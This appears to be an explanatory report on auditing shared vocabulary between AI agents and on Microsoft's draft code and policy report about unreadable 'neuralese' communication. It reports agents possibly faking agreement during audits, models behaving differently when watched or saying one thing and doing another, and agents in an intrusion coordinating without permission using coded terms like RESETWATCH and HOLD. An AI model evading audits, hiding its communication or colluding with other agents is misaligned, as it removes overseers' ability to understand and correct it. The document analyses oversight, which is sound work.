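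The last experiment used real language models. The researchers fine-tuned two versions of a small Qwen model on different examples of content moderation, then tested six terms with a threshold of 6%. Only "benign" and "sensitive" passed. Disagreement on 50 new events fell from 5.3% with all six terms to 2.6% with those two. Two terms and 50 events allow at most 100 comparisons, so 2.6% is at most two or three contradictions.

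The terms that failed were "harmful", "misleading", "spam" and "escalate". Moderators could hardly do their job without them, so these agents would have to renegotiate the terms or refer many cases to a person. A looser threshold would let more terms pass but allow more disagreement. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest thresholds of 2–5% for critical uses and 10–20% for exploratory ones.

The guarantee also covers only one term at a time. Two agents might agree on "high" and on "risk" but disagree on "high-risk". If a decision depends on five terms, each with an independent 5% chance of disagreement, the agents could disagree on at least one in about 23% of cases (1 − 0.95⁵). The protocol compares two agents, so certifying every pair in a team of ten would take 45 sets of comparisons, although each agent would have to judge each event only once.

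The protocol assumes that agents answer honestly during the audit. Schoenegger and colleagues argue that faking agreement would take planning that is probably beyond current models, because an agent would have to recognise the audit, answer consistently throughout and switch back later. The assumption of honesty looks less safe since AISI found in December that some models change their behaviour when they think they are being watched. Schoenegger and colleagues do suggest audits at random times, which would be harder to anticipate.

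### Why certified terms may still be unclear to people

Certification tests whether two agents agree with each other, not whether they use a word as people do. If two agents had both learned to call the same colourless object "red", they would never contradict each other about it. Two copies of o3 would probably also agree on how to use "fudge". Both words could get perfect scores and still mislead human readers.

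The ledger would at least help an auditor find out what a word means. If it showed that both agents answered yes to "fudge" for an agent that had deliberately broken a tool, the auditor could work out that the word meant sabotage. But the auditor would need to look through the examples, because the certificate itself would give no reason to be suspicious.

A tester could solve this by replacing one of the two agents with a person. The formula would stay the same, and a term would pass only if the agent and the person applied it to the same events. Testing 500 terms with the minimum of 52 comparisons each would require 26,000 judgments from the person, or about 72 hours of work at ten seconds per judgment. That is practical for a vocabulary that stays the same for months, but not for one that agents invent and abandon within days. The result would also apply only to people who use the terms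 as that person does, and an engineer and a nurse may use "critical" differently.

### Microsoft's code and its proposals for law

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published on 14 September 2026, applies to the company's in-house models. Models should keep their reasoning visible and be unable to conceal actions or obscure communication, according to IT-Online's *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (2026). Any agents they delegate work to must follow safety limits at least as strict. Scribner reports that the code prohibits neuralese for reasoning and communicating with other AI systems.

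Microsoft's draft code of conduct for AI models doesn't yet govern any finished model. IT-Online reports that Microsoft opened the draft to six weeks of public comment and plans to use a revised version from 2027. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) also describes the 37-page document as a guide for development in 2027 and beyond.

Engineers could enforce the ban on vectors by letting agents communicate only in text. A Microsoft model that followed the rule also couldn't exchange vectors with another company's model, because both models have to take part. A ban on obscure text is harder to enforce, because whether text is obscure depends on who has to understand it and how much help they get. Microsoft would have to test the text on real readers and decide whether they could use a glossary.

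Microsoft's report *AI Safety Can't Wait*, published on 8 December, is addressed to governments. Baronchelli writes that the report proposes giving advanced agents more autonomy in research and development only if they can be monitored. It quotes the reason from the draft code: "[I]f humans can't understand it, humans can't oversee it." But Faisal (2026) writes in *Microsoft Warns AI Agents Are Talking in 'Neuralese' Humans Can't Read* that Microsoft accepts in the report that readable reasoning isn't enough, because some advanced models have said one thing and done another.

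Some coverage went further. The headline of IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That AI Agents Are Using a Language Humans Can't Understand* (2026) adds that Microsoft "Wants It Banned". The line below the headline is narrower and refers to restrictions on reasoning and communicating in numbers "without meaningful human oversight". Giella (2026), in *Microsoft warns AI companies can’t be trusted to police themselves*, lists the report's five recommendations for US legislation:

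- Set legal limits on developing and using the most dangerous AI capabilities.
- Regulate the safety of the most advanced models, including through government evaluations.
- Involve the wider technology industry in preventing misuse, for example by making cloud providers identify customers who use AI models.
- Prepare society to withstand and respond to AI incidents.
- Strengthen international cooperation.

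None of these headings mentions the language agents use. Lawmakers could treat communication in vectors as a dangerous capability, or have government evaluators test whether people can follow agents' messages, but either would require more specific rules. The draft code's ban on neuralese applies only to Microsoft's own models.

Competition is part of the case for a law. Faisal reports Smith's argument that even the most safety-minded laboratories rush ahead because they fear losing ground to competitors. Companies could give up readable messages for the same reason. A company that kept its agents to text, which is easier to oversee, would be at a disadvantage against rivals using faster vectors, whereas a law would put the same limit on all of them. Microsoft wants Congress to pass AI safety legislation in the first half of 2027.

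A law that required readable text everywhere would also ban vectors where little is at stake, such as between two copies of a model sorting photographs. Making readability a condition for greater autonomy, as Microsoft proposes for research and development, would leave developers free to use vectors where a mistake would do little harm. Regulators would then have to decide which uses meet that description.

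### Smith's claim that agents already use neuralese

According to Faisal, Smith warns that agents are starting to find each other without being told to, and to communicate in neuralese, which Faisal describes as dense internal numbers that people can't readily interpret.

There is good evidence that agents have found each other without permission. Baronchelli notes that Microsoft's report lists the Hugging Face intrusion among its examples. But those agents communicated in text, though an outsider would have to learn what names such as RESETWATCH and HOLD meant.

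The evidence for communication in vectors comes from experiments in which researchers set up the vector channels on purpose. Scribner cites 2017 work by Andreas and colleagues, Zou and colleagues' teams of agents, and Meta's 2024 paper on Coconut, a system in which a model reasoned without turning its thoughts into words. The Coconut paper is about how one model reasons, not how agents talk to each other.

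Neither the intrusion nor these experiments show agents in ordinary use choosing to exchange vectors. Some messages from the intrusion might count as neuralese under Microsoft's broad definition, but this evidence doesn't support Smith's claim if neuralese is meant in Faisal's numerical sense. A rule that prohibited only vectors would have allowed agents to post RESETWATCH and HOLD.
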